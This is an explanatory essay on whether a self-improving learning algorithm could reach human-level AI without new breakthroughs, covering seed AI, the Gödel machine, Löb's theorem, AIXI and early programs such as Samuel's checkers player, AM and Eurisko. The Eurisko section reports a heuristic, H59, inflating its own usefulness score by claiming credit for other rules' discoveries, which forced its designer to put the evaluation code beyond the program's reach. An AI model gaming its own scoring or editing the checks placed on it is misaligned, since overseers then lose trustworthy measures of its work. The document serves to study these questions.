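# Could a Self-Improving Learning Algorithm Reach Human-Level Intelligence Without New Scientific Breakthroughs?

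## What the question asks and which routes have been proposed

Self-improving AI is software that makes lasting changes to itself and does its work better afterwards. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem to study, as Hall recounts in *Self-improving AI* (2007). Researchers have disagreed ever since about how capable such a program could become and how much people would have to discover before it could start improving itself.

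The phrase "without new scientific breakthroughs" can be read in two ways. A breakthrough here means a new idea that makes possible gains that tuning and enlarging existing methods would not reach. On the *known-methods reading*, existing methods are enough, given more computers and better tuning. On the *handover reading*, new ideas may well be necessary, but the system can find them itself, so people do not have to supply them.

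The same event can support one reading and contradict the other. If an AI system invented a replacement for today's neural networks and used it to reach human level, the handover reading would be right and the known-methods reading wrong. If engineers reached human level by tuning known methods, with no AI doing any research, the known-methods reading would be right and the handover reading untested.

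On the handover reading, the system must be good enough at research to find the missing ideas while it still lacks whatever those ideas would give it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that some critics call this a Catch 22. Part of the answer is that machine ability is uneven. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, observe that current models already surpass people in many respects without being general. Their list of recent machine-made results includes a proof about the breakdown of solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. So a system might be a strong researcher and still fail at tasks any office worker can do. However, proof checkers can verify mathematical results, while an idea about how machines should learn usually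 has to wait for an experiment.

### Human level, and how a present-day model is made

"Human-level" has no agreed definition. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, described the goal as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, proposed an employment test that asks which of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal and dishwasher, a machine could do. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median person on most cognitive tasks. A slightly higher bar that excludes physical work suits the present question best, so human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do.

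Language models are the systems closest to that bar. Each starts as a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are more or less random at first. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. A training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

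Fine-tuning follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on many examples of tasks and correct responses, according to a glossary from the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model, scores the attempts. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have recently begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more.

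After that, the developer freezes the parameters. Users interact with the frozen model through a scaffold, the surrounding code, tools, prompts and memory that turn the model into an agent able to carry out a long task. The model can also use more computation on a hard problem by reasoning at length or trying many solutions.

The learning algorithm is the procedure, written by people, of predicting, scoring and adjusting. It is distinct from anything the model has learned, and it no longer runs when the released model is in ordinary use.

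### Four things a system might improve

A system could improve its answers, its learned parameters, its surrounding code or its learning algorithm. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, write any such step as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", whatever proposes changes, judges them and puts them into effect. The subscript k counts versions. (They also count the training environment, such as the stock of practice tasks, as something that can improve.)

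When a model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one, X is the answer, and the system gains no lasting ability. If developers instead train the model on its solutions that passed a check, X is the parameters, and the gain lasts. The gain also lasts when an agent rewrites its own prompts or tools, which changes its surrounding code. All of this can happen without any change to the process I. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review centred on robots, calls this fixed-process learning.

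Improvement becomes recursive when it changes I, the system's improver. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a useful test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. A better learning algorithm passes if the system goes on to use it, but a better answer does not. Changes to parameters or code may pass or fail, depending on what those parameters or code do. For example, a model that gets better at translation has only gained an ability, but one that gets better at designing training runs, and then designs the next one, has changed its own improver.

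Passing that test does not show how large the effect is. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a way to measure it. The old system must have contributed causally to its successor, and the successor must then achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a greater one with the same resources. Extra hardware alone does not qualify. Yampolskiy points out that a system that buys more memory runs better but does not get better at improving itself. To do that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

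Some writers use "recursive improvement" more broadly than others, which matters when reading claims that it has already begun. Genewein and colleagues include loops that run through data alone, such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess, shogi and Go by training on games against itself. Its better play produced better training data, but the rule that turned games into new parameters never changed. For the handover reading, a stricter usage that excludes such loops is more useful, because AlphaZero could not have discovered a new way to learn.

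### The routes

The proposals are older than the present technology. Nilsson's 2008 lecture listed six things that AI researchers had tried:

- programming activities that seem to require intelligence, such as game playing;
- programming underlying processes, such as search and logical reasoning;
- imitating the brain;
- simulating ever more complex organisms;
- simulating evolution;
- educating simple, child-like programs.

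He asked whether some combination of the skills, or of the processes, would reach human-level intelligence, and answered that we would have to wait and see. His list of available tools already included neural networks, backpropagation (the method for calculating how each parameter should change) and reinforcement learning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came nine years later.

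The oldest proposed route is to educate a machine. Turing (1950) estimated that a program able to pass for human in typed conversation might need up to a billion binary digits. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and then teaching it. He didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. The experimenter would have a great advantage, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation that might fix it.

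In this scheme, people search for the learning algorithm that the machine uses to learn. Turing explained that a machine with fixed rules can still change because learning alters only lesser rules of "ephemeral validity". He also argued that rewards and punishments can carry no more information than the number of times the teacher applies them, so the machine needs a language as well.

A *seed AI* would take over the experimenter's job, which makes it the purest form of the handover reading. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry defines as a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, up to human level and beyond. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. Good's machine,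 however, starts above human level, which a seed AI would first have to reach. The Gödel machine is a related formal design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. McCarthy thought in 2007 that an AI could probably bootstrap itself by thinking about AI, but that the field had not reached the level at which the process could begin. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

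The route of accumulated advances needs no such program. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation required for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely because many small changes add up. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* argues that returns diminish at each level of a system, from hardware to master algorithm, but that gains across some thirty sublevels could multiply. Thirty separate gains of 10 percent would multiply to a factor of about 17. The paper concludes that the result could be a mild superintelligence even without recursion, but it assumes a system that is already general. The efficiency estimate has a similar limitation for the known-methods reading. It measures the drop in computation needed for abilities that machines already have, and that drop need not produce a missing ability.

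Hybrid systems join learning with hand-written rules or exact tools, in the hope that another branch of AI may already have the missing ability. Turing allowed for a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. McCarthy described a minority who expected large numbers of ordinary programs and vast knowledge bases to reach human-level intelligence. Nilsson's examples of educable programs included "CYC bootstrapping", named after Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense facts. Expert systems, which reason with rules that people write, belong to the same family, and so does a language model that uses a code interpreter for arithmetic.

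Another proposal is to combine whole AI systems. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group of AI agents might solve problems that no single agent could, as a research institute does with people. They say that someone could design such a group, or that it could grow out of a market in AI services, a possibility they credit to Eric Drexler. Today's groups gain mostly by working in parallel, and nobody knows yet how much copies of one model can gain from specialising, as people do.

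The view opposed to all of these routes is that a new paradigm must come first. McCarthy (2004) argued that more of the same, such as computers a thousand times faster, more facts in Cyc, and bigger neural nets, would not be enough. Because no one can predict when fundamental new ideas will arrive, he thought reaching human level might take five years or five hundred. Some of his evidence is now outdated. In 2007 he cited weak Go programs and programs' limited ability to learn by reading, but neural networks have since mastered Go, and language models get most of their knowledge from text.

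The view persists. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the present recipe, unchanged, will not reach human level. The missing pieces they name include learning that continues after release (continual learning), much longer working memory and sound decisions in interactive settings. They class work on these as *evolution* of the current paradigm and reserve *paradigm shift* for changes such as a completely novel architecture or optimisation procedure. Much of the dispute over the known-methods reading therefore depends on whether a working method for continual learning would count as one more advance or as a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems short of human level may speed up the search for a new paradigm, so the handover reading could still be right even if the known-methods reading failed.

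### DeepMind's four pathways

*From AGI to ASI* also gives the fullest recent account of proposed routes, but those routes start at human-level intelligence and lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The four routes can run in parallel, and each has a rough counterpart among the routes to human-level intelligence.

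| Pathway from AGI to ASI | Main uncertainty, according to Genewein and colleagues | Counterpart below human level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling compute, models and data | Whether scale brings broad new abilities or diminishing returns | Accumulated advances |
| Algorithmic paradigm shift | Technological progress of this kind is very hard to predict | A new paradigm first |
| Groups of cooperating agents | Nobody understands well what emerges from large groups | Many cooperating systems |
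| Recursive improvement | No precedent to fit a forecast to; growth could explode or taper off | Seed AI |

The counterparts are weaker than they look. Genewein and colleagues argue, plausibly, that AGI systems no better than people at AI research would still speed it up, because developers could run many copies at high speed. That argument is much less convincing for systems below human level, because running more copies of a system that cannot judge which experiments are worth running does not supply that judgment.

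### Plateaus, and getting off one alone

A plateau is a level at which further rounds of the same process bring little or no gain. Yampolskiy gives the example of running a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more the gain is zero. Hall reports that by 2007 learning programs had stalled so regularly that many researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

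Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size and grows if it is above. He thought most minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. If each idea leads to half an idea more, one idea from outside yields two in total, counting the original. At nine-tenths, it yields ten, and above one there is no limit. A system on a plateau has stopped producing successors and needs another input from outside.

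To escape a stall alone, a system would have to restart its progress without human help. Developers might well restart it with fresh data, a new verifier or a larger computer, but that would not count as escaping alone. The system itself would have to detect that it had stalled, propose a change outside the range its current process searches, establish that the change was an improvement, and keep it. Establishing the improvement may be the hardest part. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem: nobody has a fast, scalable measure of general ability, and without one a self-improvement loop may stall or degenerate.

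McCarthy made this kind of independence a requirement for human-level AI, which must not depend on a person to revise its concepts when it meets new problems. Most people may not meet that requirement themselves. Hall suspected that the average individual mind falls just short of unlimited self-improvement. His best evidence that such improvement is possible was the scientific community, which overcomes its own limits through paradigm shifts. A fair test of whether a system can escape its limits would let it be a community too, with as many copies and as much internal disagreement as it needs, but no human members.

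## Theory of a program that rewrites itself

The theory of self-improving machines began with a machine already more intelligent than any person. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument from there is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
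2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. If the first machine is the best that people can build, and it designs machines better than people do, then it can build something better than itself. But the premises don't guarantee that the next machine can do the same, because its extra intelligence might make it only slightly better at designing machines.

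Good's argument also assumes that the first machine already exists. He thought people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design it. He guessed that it would contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn partly from reward and punishment. He also thought that once a machine had ordinary human ability, doubling the spending on it would probably be enough to reach ultraintelligence.

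In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In his argument, getting from human level to AI+ requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm probably qualifies. Copying a brain into software may not, because making the copy more faithful would not make it more intelligent than the original.

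Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it holds, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however many generations follow.

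Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. His main example is that a fairly small difference in design capacity, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. But Turing also had mathematical training and earlier work to build on. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's defence fails and that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Growth models, which a later section covers, are a better way to settle this dispute than thought experiments.

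Good's argument starts with a machine above human level and Chalmers's with one at human level, so neither gives a reason to think that a system *below* human level could improve itself up to it. Chalmers recognized that the recursion could in principle start lower, with a weak system that happened to be able to improve itself, but he thought it far from obvious that any such system exists, and humans were still the clearest case of something able to amplify intelligence.

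### Seed AI and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing argument with his idea of a seed AI. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued over whether one seed AI could quickly pull ahead of everyone else ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff).

Yudkowsky observes that, so far, whatever does the improving has been separate from whatever gets improved. Evolution shaped brains, and brains produced science, but science has not redesigned the brain. A program that can edit its own design would be both the improver and the thing improved. In Yampolskiy's summary of Yudkowsky's terms, a *cascade* is one development leading to another, a *cycle* is a repeatable cascade whose results feed back into the process that began it, and an *insight* is new information that greatly increases the ability to optimise. A seed AI would need cycles strong enough to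 keep going, and enough insights to carry it past the points where the cycles weaken.

Because machine ability is uneven, this answers the objection about starting level, at least in outline. Chalmers's analysis shows that a seed would need some ability, such as programming, in which each gain produces at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have more of it. The seed would then need a way to acquire the abilities it lacked. Chalmers lists this as a possible obstacle, since skill at programming might not bring other skills with it, but adds that a brilliant programmer needs only to be able to build systems that have those skills.

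Nobody knows how capable the seed would have to be. Yampolskiy guesses roughly human level, without excluding something lower, and warns that even human level may not be enough. People carry their own source code, in the form of DNA, and have not worked out how it produces their intelligence. I find the comparison only partly convincing, because a program can copy its code, change one part and rerun it the same afternoon, which a person cannot do with a brain.

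Hanson, an economist, replied that technology improves through many small contributions from people and firms who mostly never meet. On this view, a capable mind consists largely of accumulated content, with no master principle to discover, and "intelligence" is a name for many separate abilities, so a program has no single quantity to increase. A lone program rewriting itself would be competing with the combined output of everyone else, and would do better to trade with them.

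Hanson's reply is a strong objection to the picture of one program in a basement, but a much weaker one to the handover reading, which doesn't require the system to work alone or quickly. If progress really consists of thousands of small contributions, then thousands of copies of an AI researcher, all able to read the published literature, could make some of them, though they would still have to do the work.

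### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the most exact design anyone has produced for a program that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose goal is to maximise expected future reward:

u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E is the expected value given the machine's information about its environment. The machine works as follows.

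1. The programmer loads two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning program, and the other is a proof searcher.
2. The software also contains axioms, the statements from which every proof starts. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what actions cost, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may behave, and the initial software itself. Self-description involves no vicious circle, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
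3. The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. Alongside each proof, it writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The permitted instructions make it impossible to insert an invalid step.
4. After each attempt, the machine checks whether it has proved one particular kind of theorem: switching to the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected reward than carrying on as before.
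5. If it has, and the stated time has not passed, the candidate takes over. It may overwrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

Some of these proofs could be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine does not have to calculate its expected reward exactly to show that the rewrite would save more time than it takes to make.

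Schmidhuber proved in his optimality theorem that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes has a higher expected reward than waiting for the searcher to find something else. He calls the change globally optimal in this sense. Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, so its value already accounts for every better candidate that the search might find later. If waiting were better, the machine could not prove that it should switch now.

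The theorem does not guarantee that a switch will ever happen. If the machine finds no proof, it keeps running its original problem solver and plateaus. The axioms can also be consistent but wrong about the environment, in which case the machine can make a "globally optimal" change that is disastrous.

Search time is another gap. The initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the time proportional to a probability, which is lower for longer programs. Schmidhuber shows that if a program w would find the proof in f steps, the searcher finds it in about f/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the probability assigned to w. Because P(w) does not depend on the difficulty of the problem, computer scientists can treat 1/P(w) as a constant and call the search optimal. But this constant can be enormous. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions and the right program is forty instructions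 long. Then 1/P(w) is 10⁴⁰, and a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need more than 300 trillion years, even if w took only one step.

A better proof searcher would help, and the optimality theorem holds for any searcher the programmer installs. Current models that find research-level proofs could replace blind enumeration. The axioms are probably the harder problem. To prove that a new learning algorithm will do better, the machine needs axioms that connect an algorithm's design to its performance on real data, and nobody has such axioms for neural networks.

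Schmidhuber argues that these limits need not worry anyone, because people cannot do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. The history of the transformer suggests that people can make progress without a proof. Its designers trained it and measured the results, without proving that it would outperform earlier networks. A Gödel machine could in principle run experiments too, since its axioms may include probabilities, but it would first have to prove that the software change leading to the experiment was worth making.

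### Proving a successor's reasoning sound

A program that acts only on what it can prove has a particular difficulty with successors that do the same. The program cannot check every proof a successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two use the same axioms, this amounts to a guarantee that everything the program itself proves is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out that guarantee. If a sufficiently strong formal system can prove that a given statement would be true if the system proved it, then the system can already prove that statement. A system that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could therefore prove any statement, including 0 = 1, which would make it worthless. The program can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

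The theorem is valid but fairly narrow. It does not stop a program from proving that a faster subroutine gives the same answers as a slower one, because that proof does not require general trust in any system's reasoning. Some researchers have tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing certainty with probability. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, settle for approximate trust over a limited number of steps. Human scientists have never proved their own reasoning sound, and some programs also work without such proofs. The theorem has no direct bearing on systems that test their successors instead of proving things about them, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after the proof-based design.

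### AIXI, an ideal without a route

AIXI, a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, assumes unlimited computation. At each step it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights.

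No computer can run this, because some of the candidate programs never finish and no general procedure can identify all of them. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but its work per decision doubles with every extra bit of permitted length. Even a limit of only 1,000 bits multiplies the work by about 10³⁰¹. Schmidhuber points out that the limited version also begins with a very long set-up phase. In a world where pressing a lever brings a reward, a Gödel machine that started with this version could quickly prove that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

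Hall took some encouragement from the theory of prediction on which AIXI builds. There appears to be no barrier to ever better approximations of ideal prediction, which would rule out any proof that machine learning must stop at some fixed level. Hall called this "only suggestive", which seems right, because even if every approximation can be improved, each improvement may need more computation than anyone could supply. AIXI defines what the best possible agent would do, but a route to human-level AI needs a series of programs that can run on available computers, and finding those is the original problem. AIXI also never rewrites itself, so it is not an example of self-improvement.

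### The bootstrap fallacy and Yampolskiy's limits

Hall collected three arguments for calling unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy". The first is that past programs, such as Eurisko, stalled. The second is that animals can learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they try. The third is that every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others, which speeds up learning in some areas but makes the learner less general.

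None of these arguments is a theorem about all possible machines. The first two generalise from particular cases, and Hall offers other cases as counterexamples. Living cells reproduce themselves, though someone who had seen only factories might conclude that no machine can. Evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds, went beyond single-celled life, though one might have expected it to stall there. Hall answers the argument about inductive bias by saying that a community can try out many biases and keep those that fit the world, even if each member is stuck with one.

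Hall's best evidence on the other side is the scientific community, but it shows nothing about minds below human level. Hall concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before unlimited feedback could begin. If that is evidence at all, it is evidence against a seed AI far below human level. In support, Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed. That prediction has not held up well, since programming has become one of the things AI does best.

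Yampolskiy's list of possible limits is longer and mixes theorems with analogies.

| Proposed limit | Standing | Bearing on reaching human level |
|---|---|---|
| Physics bounds speed, memory and energy | Established | None, since a brain already works within these bounds |
| Rice's theorem: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property | Theorem | Rules out a universal test for "more intelligent", but not tests of particular programs |
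| No free lunch: averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats another | Theorem | Slight, because real problems have patterns that a method can exploit |
| A system may be too complex to understand itself | Plausibility argument | Serious only if improvement requires full understanding |
| Undetected errors build up over generations | Plausibility argument | Could stall a real system; experiments would have to show how often |
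| Producing more intelligence is like building a perpetual motion machine | Analogy | None, as nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence |

Engineers routinely improve neural networks whose inner workings they cannot explain, which suggests that a program may not need to understand itself to improve itself. The argument that it does is still intuitive, since a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a system may become harder for itself to understand as it grows more complex.

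A theorem by Matt Mahoney, which Yampolskiy reports, sounds more damaging. If a program produces a sequence of improved versions of itself, the algorithmic complexity of the nth version (the length of the shortest program that produces it) grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because version n can be recreated from just version 1 and the number n. A million rewrites therefore add at most about 20 bits.

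Yampolskiy concludes from this that very little knowledge gain is possible in practice. But the bound measures how briefly someone could describe the final program, and a program with a short description can be extremely capable. For example, the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training code are short, and anyone who also had the random numbers from the training run could recreate the final player from them. Yet training took the network from random play to superhuman play. The bound also applies only to a closed system, whereas a real one can take in data from outside.

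Yampolskiy also tries to prove outright that a program cannot gain new abilities by rewriting itself. He argues that if a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would prove that no child can learn algebra. It fails because "can solve" first refers to what the program can do now, and later to what it could eventually do after changing.

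Yampolskiy also lists the evaluation problem, which deserves more attention than the theorems. Most changes make a system better at some things and worse at others, and there is no general way to decide which version to keep if, for example, one is better at chess and another at poker. There is also no general way for a system to test for intelligence above its own. This second problem is less pressing for a system below human level, because people have plenty of tests that it would still fail.

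### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a precise minimum requirement for lasting self-improvement. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines can build others at least as complex as themselves if they are above a critical level of complexity, and only simpler ones if they are below it. They suggest that the equivalent threshold for self-improving AI is *introspection*, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation.

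Zhang and colleagues' construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s. Roughly, for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. It follows that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Zhang and colleagues choose a transformation that simulates the program for at most T steps, evaluates the result, and modifies the code accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself. If the evaluator is a proof checker and the modifier is a proof searcher, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, so it has the same optimality guarantee, with the same gaps.

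They prove three main results about such programs. The first is that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites. In the proof, the program counts through every possible string of text, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the target. Counting would eventually produce the text of a human-level AI in the same way, but it would take longer than a human lifetime.

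Another result is that no evaluator can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. This is Rice's theorem again.

The claim about a threshold depends on the remaining result, which is that a system able to compute and carry out *any* specified edit to *any* part of itself must contain a complete, compact description of itself and a mechanism for expanding it. The proof is valid, but it makes two strong assumptions. The first is that nothing outside the system supplies its code. Real systems can read their code and parameters from a disk, and that hardly seems to count as human help with finding new ideas. The second is that the system can make every possible edit, though it needs only some useful ones to improve. An AI doing research might even design and train an entirely new network without any description of itself, much as people built language models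 without a description of the brain.

So the theorem establishes what *complete* self-modification requires, which is more than recursive self-improvement needs. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture, limit it to their formal model, and note that crossing it would not guarantee better performance.

Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", and the evidence they review is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but a study of 21 models found no such advantage. They add that a model has far too many parameters to read at once. This limits self-inspection, but a model can change billions of parameters without reading them by writing a program to do it, as training code already does.

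## Self-improving programs before language models

Before language models, self-improving programs tested their changes instead of proving that the changes would help. Each program made a change, measured the result and kept the change if the result looked better. The programs differed in how much of themselves they could change and in what measured the results.

### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time. It chose moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum:

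score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t compares the two sides on some measure, such as mobility, and each w is a weight. Samuel supplied the measures, and the program had to find the weights.

To correct its scoring formula, the program needed a more reliable score to compare against. Samuel used look-ahead to produce one, because even a crude formula becomes more reliable when applied several moves later. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given the board one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the formula had probably scored the earlier board too low, and the terms that had favoured the program needed more weight.

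For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted the weights in its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the formula had reached a point where no small change would help. This reset was automatic, although Samuel had designed it and could also intervene by hand.

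The program could not change the piece-advantage term. Samuel noticed that without this fixed term, the program could make its scores agree perfectly by measuring something useless and constant, such as the number of squares on the board.

Over the first 28 games, Alpha went from very poor play to what Samuel describes as "a better-than-average player". It still had odd gaps, such as being unable to win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then made the learning steadier, and in another 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first set. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula for part of the second set.

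The list of measures limited how far this could go. Samuel had written 38, of which the program used 16 at a time. It could replace the least useful with others from the list, but it could not invent new ones, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had also tried and failed to program some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. He judged that his tests had reached diminishing returns. In the 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported much stronger play from a new scoring method he had devised and from better use of recorded games, but the program still could not outplay masters.

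### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat designed programs to find new concepts on their own. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) described AM, a program that started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as union. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the theorem that every whole number above one has a unique factorisation into primes. AM used 243 heuristics, rules of thumb of the form "if this holds, try that". Some proposed new concepts, and others rated how interesting the results were.

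AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and its discoveries eventually dried up. Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, a program that stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that heuristics could operate on heuristics. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), traces one example:

1. One heuristic recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded, and so picked out a rule called H12.
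2. Another heuristic generalised H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or".
3. The new version claimed to be relevant much more often, but never turned out to be useful more often.
4. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
5. Eurisko tried these out, kept records of how they performed, and made that one permanent, along with a variant of another.

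This change meets the earlier test for recursive improvement because it altered how Eurisko would make later heuristics. However, the gain was tiny, and Yampolskiy expects the improvements of a truly recursive system to become more substantial over time.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Each ship has about 50 parameters with some ten values each, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko won the 1981 national tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent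 lost 5, which left Eurisko with about 80 ships against 15.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Its earlier designs were now largely useless, but many of its general rules still worked, such as one recommending nearly extreme solutions. Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the game and had learned little about naval warfare. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99.

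Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40, adding that neither could have won alone. He had entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. During some 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every twelve hours, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs. But under the handover reading, a system must sort good rules from bad by itself, and Lenat did much of that sorting.

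Without protection, Eurisko's system for rating its own heuristics was easy to corrupt. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a usefulness score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat eventually found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko could have edited any safeguard he wrote in the same way, so he moved part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Eurisko therefore needed a fixed method of evaluation, which limited how much of itself it could rewrite.

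Eurisko's attempts at deeper changes to itself mostly failed. Lenat had stored the control code, which selected the next task, in a form that Eurisko could modify. He reports that modifying it always produced bugs, and blames the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. Eurisko occasionally sped up its other code by substituting a faster test for equality, but most such substitutions also caused bugs.

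### Why progress ran out

At first Lenat thought AM had declined simply because it lacked a way to find new heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and Brown put much more weight on representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas.

AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a list of lists, another meaningful concept. Small changes to short definitions often produced something meaningful because Lisp is so close to mathematics. But as AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and similar changes usually produced nonsense.

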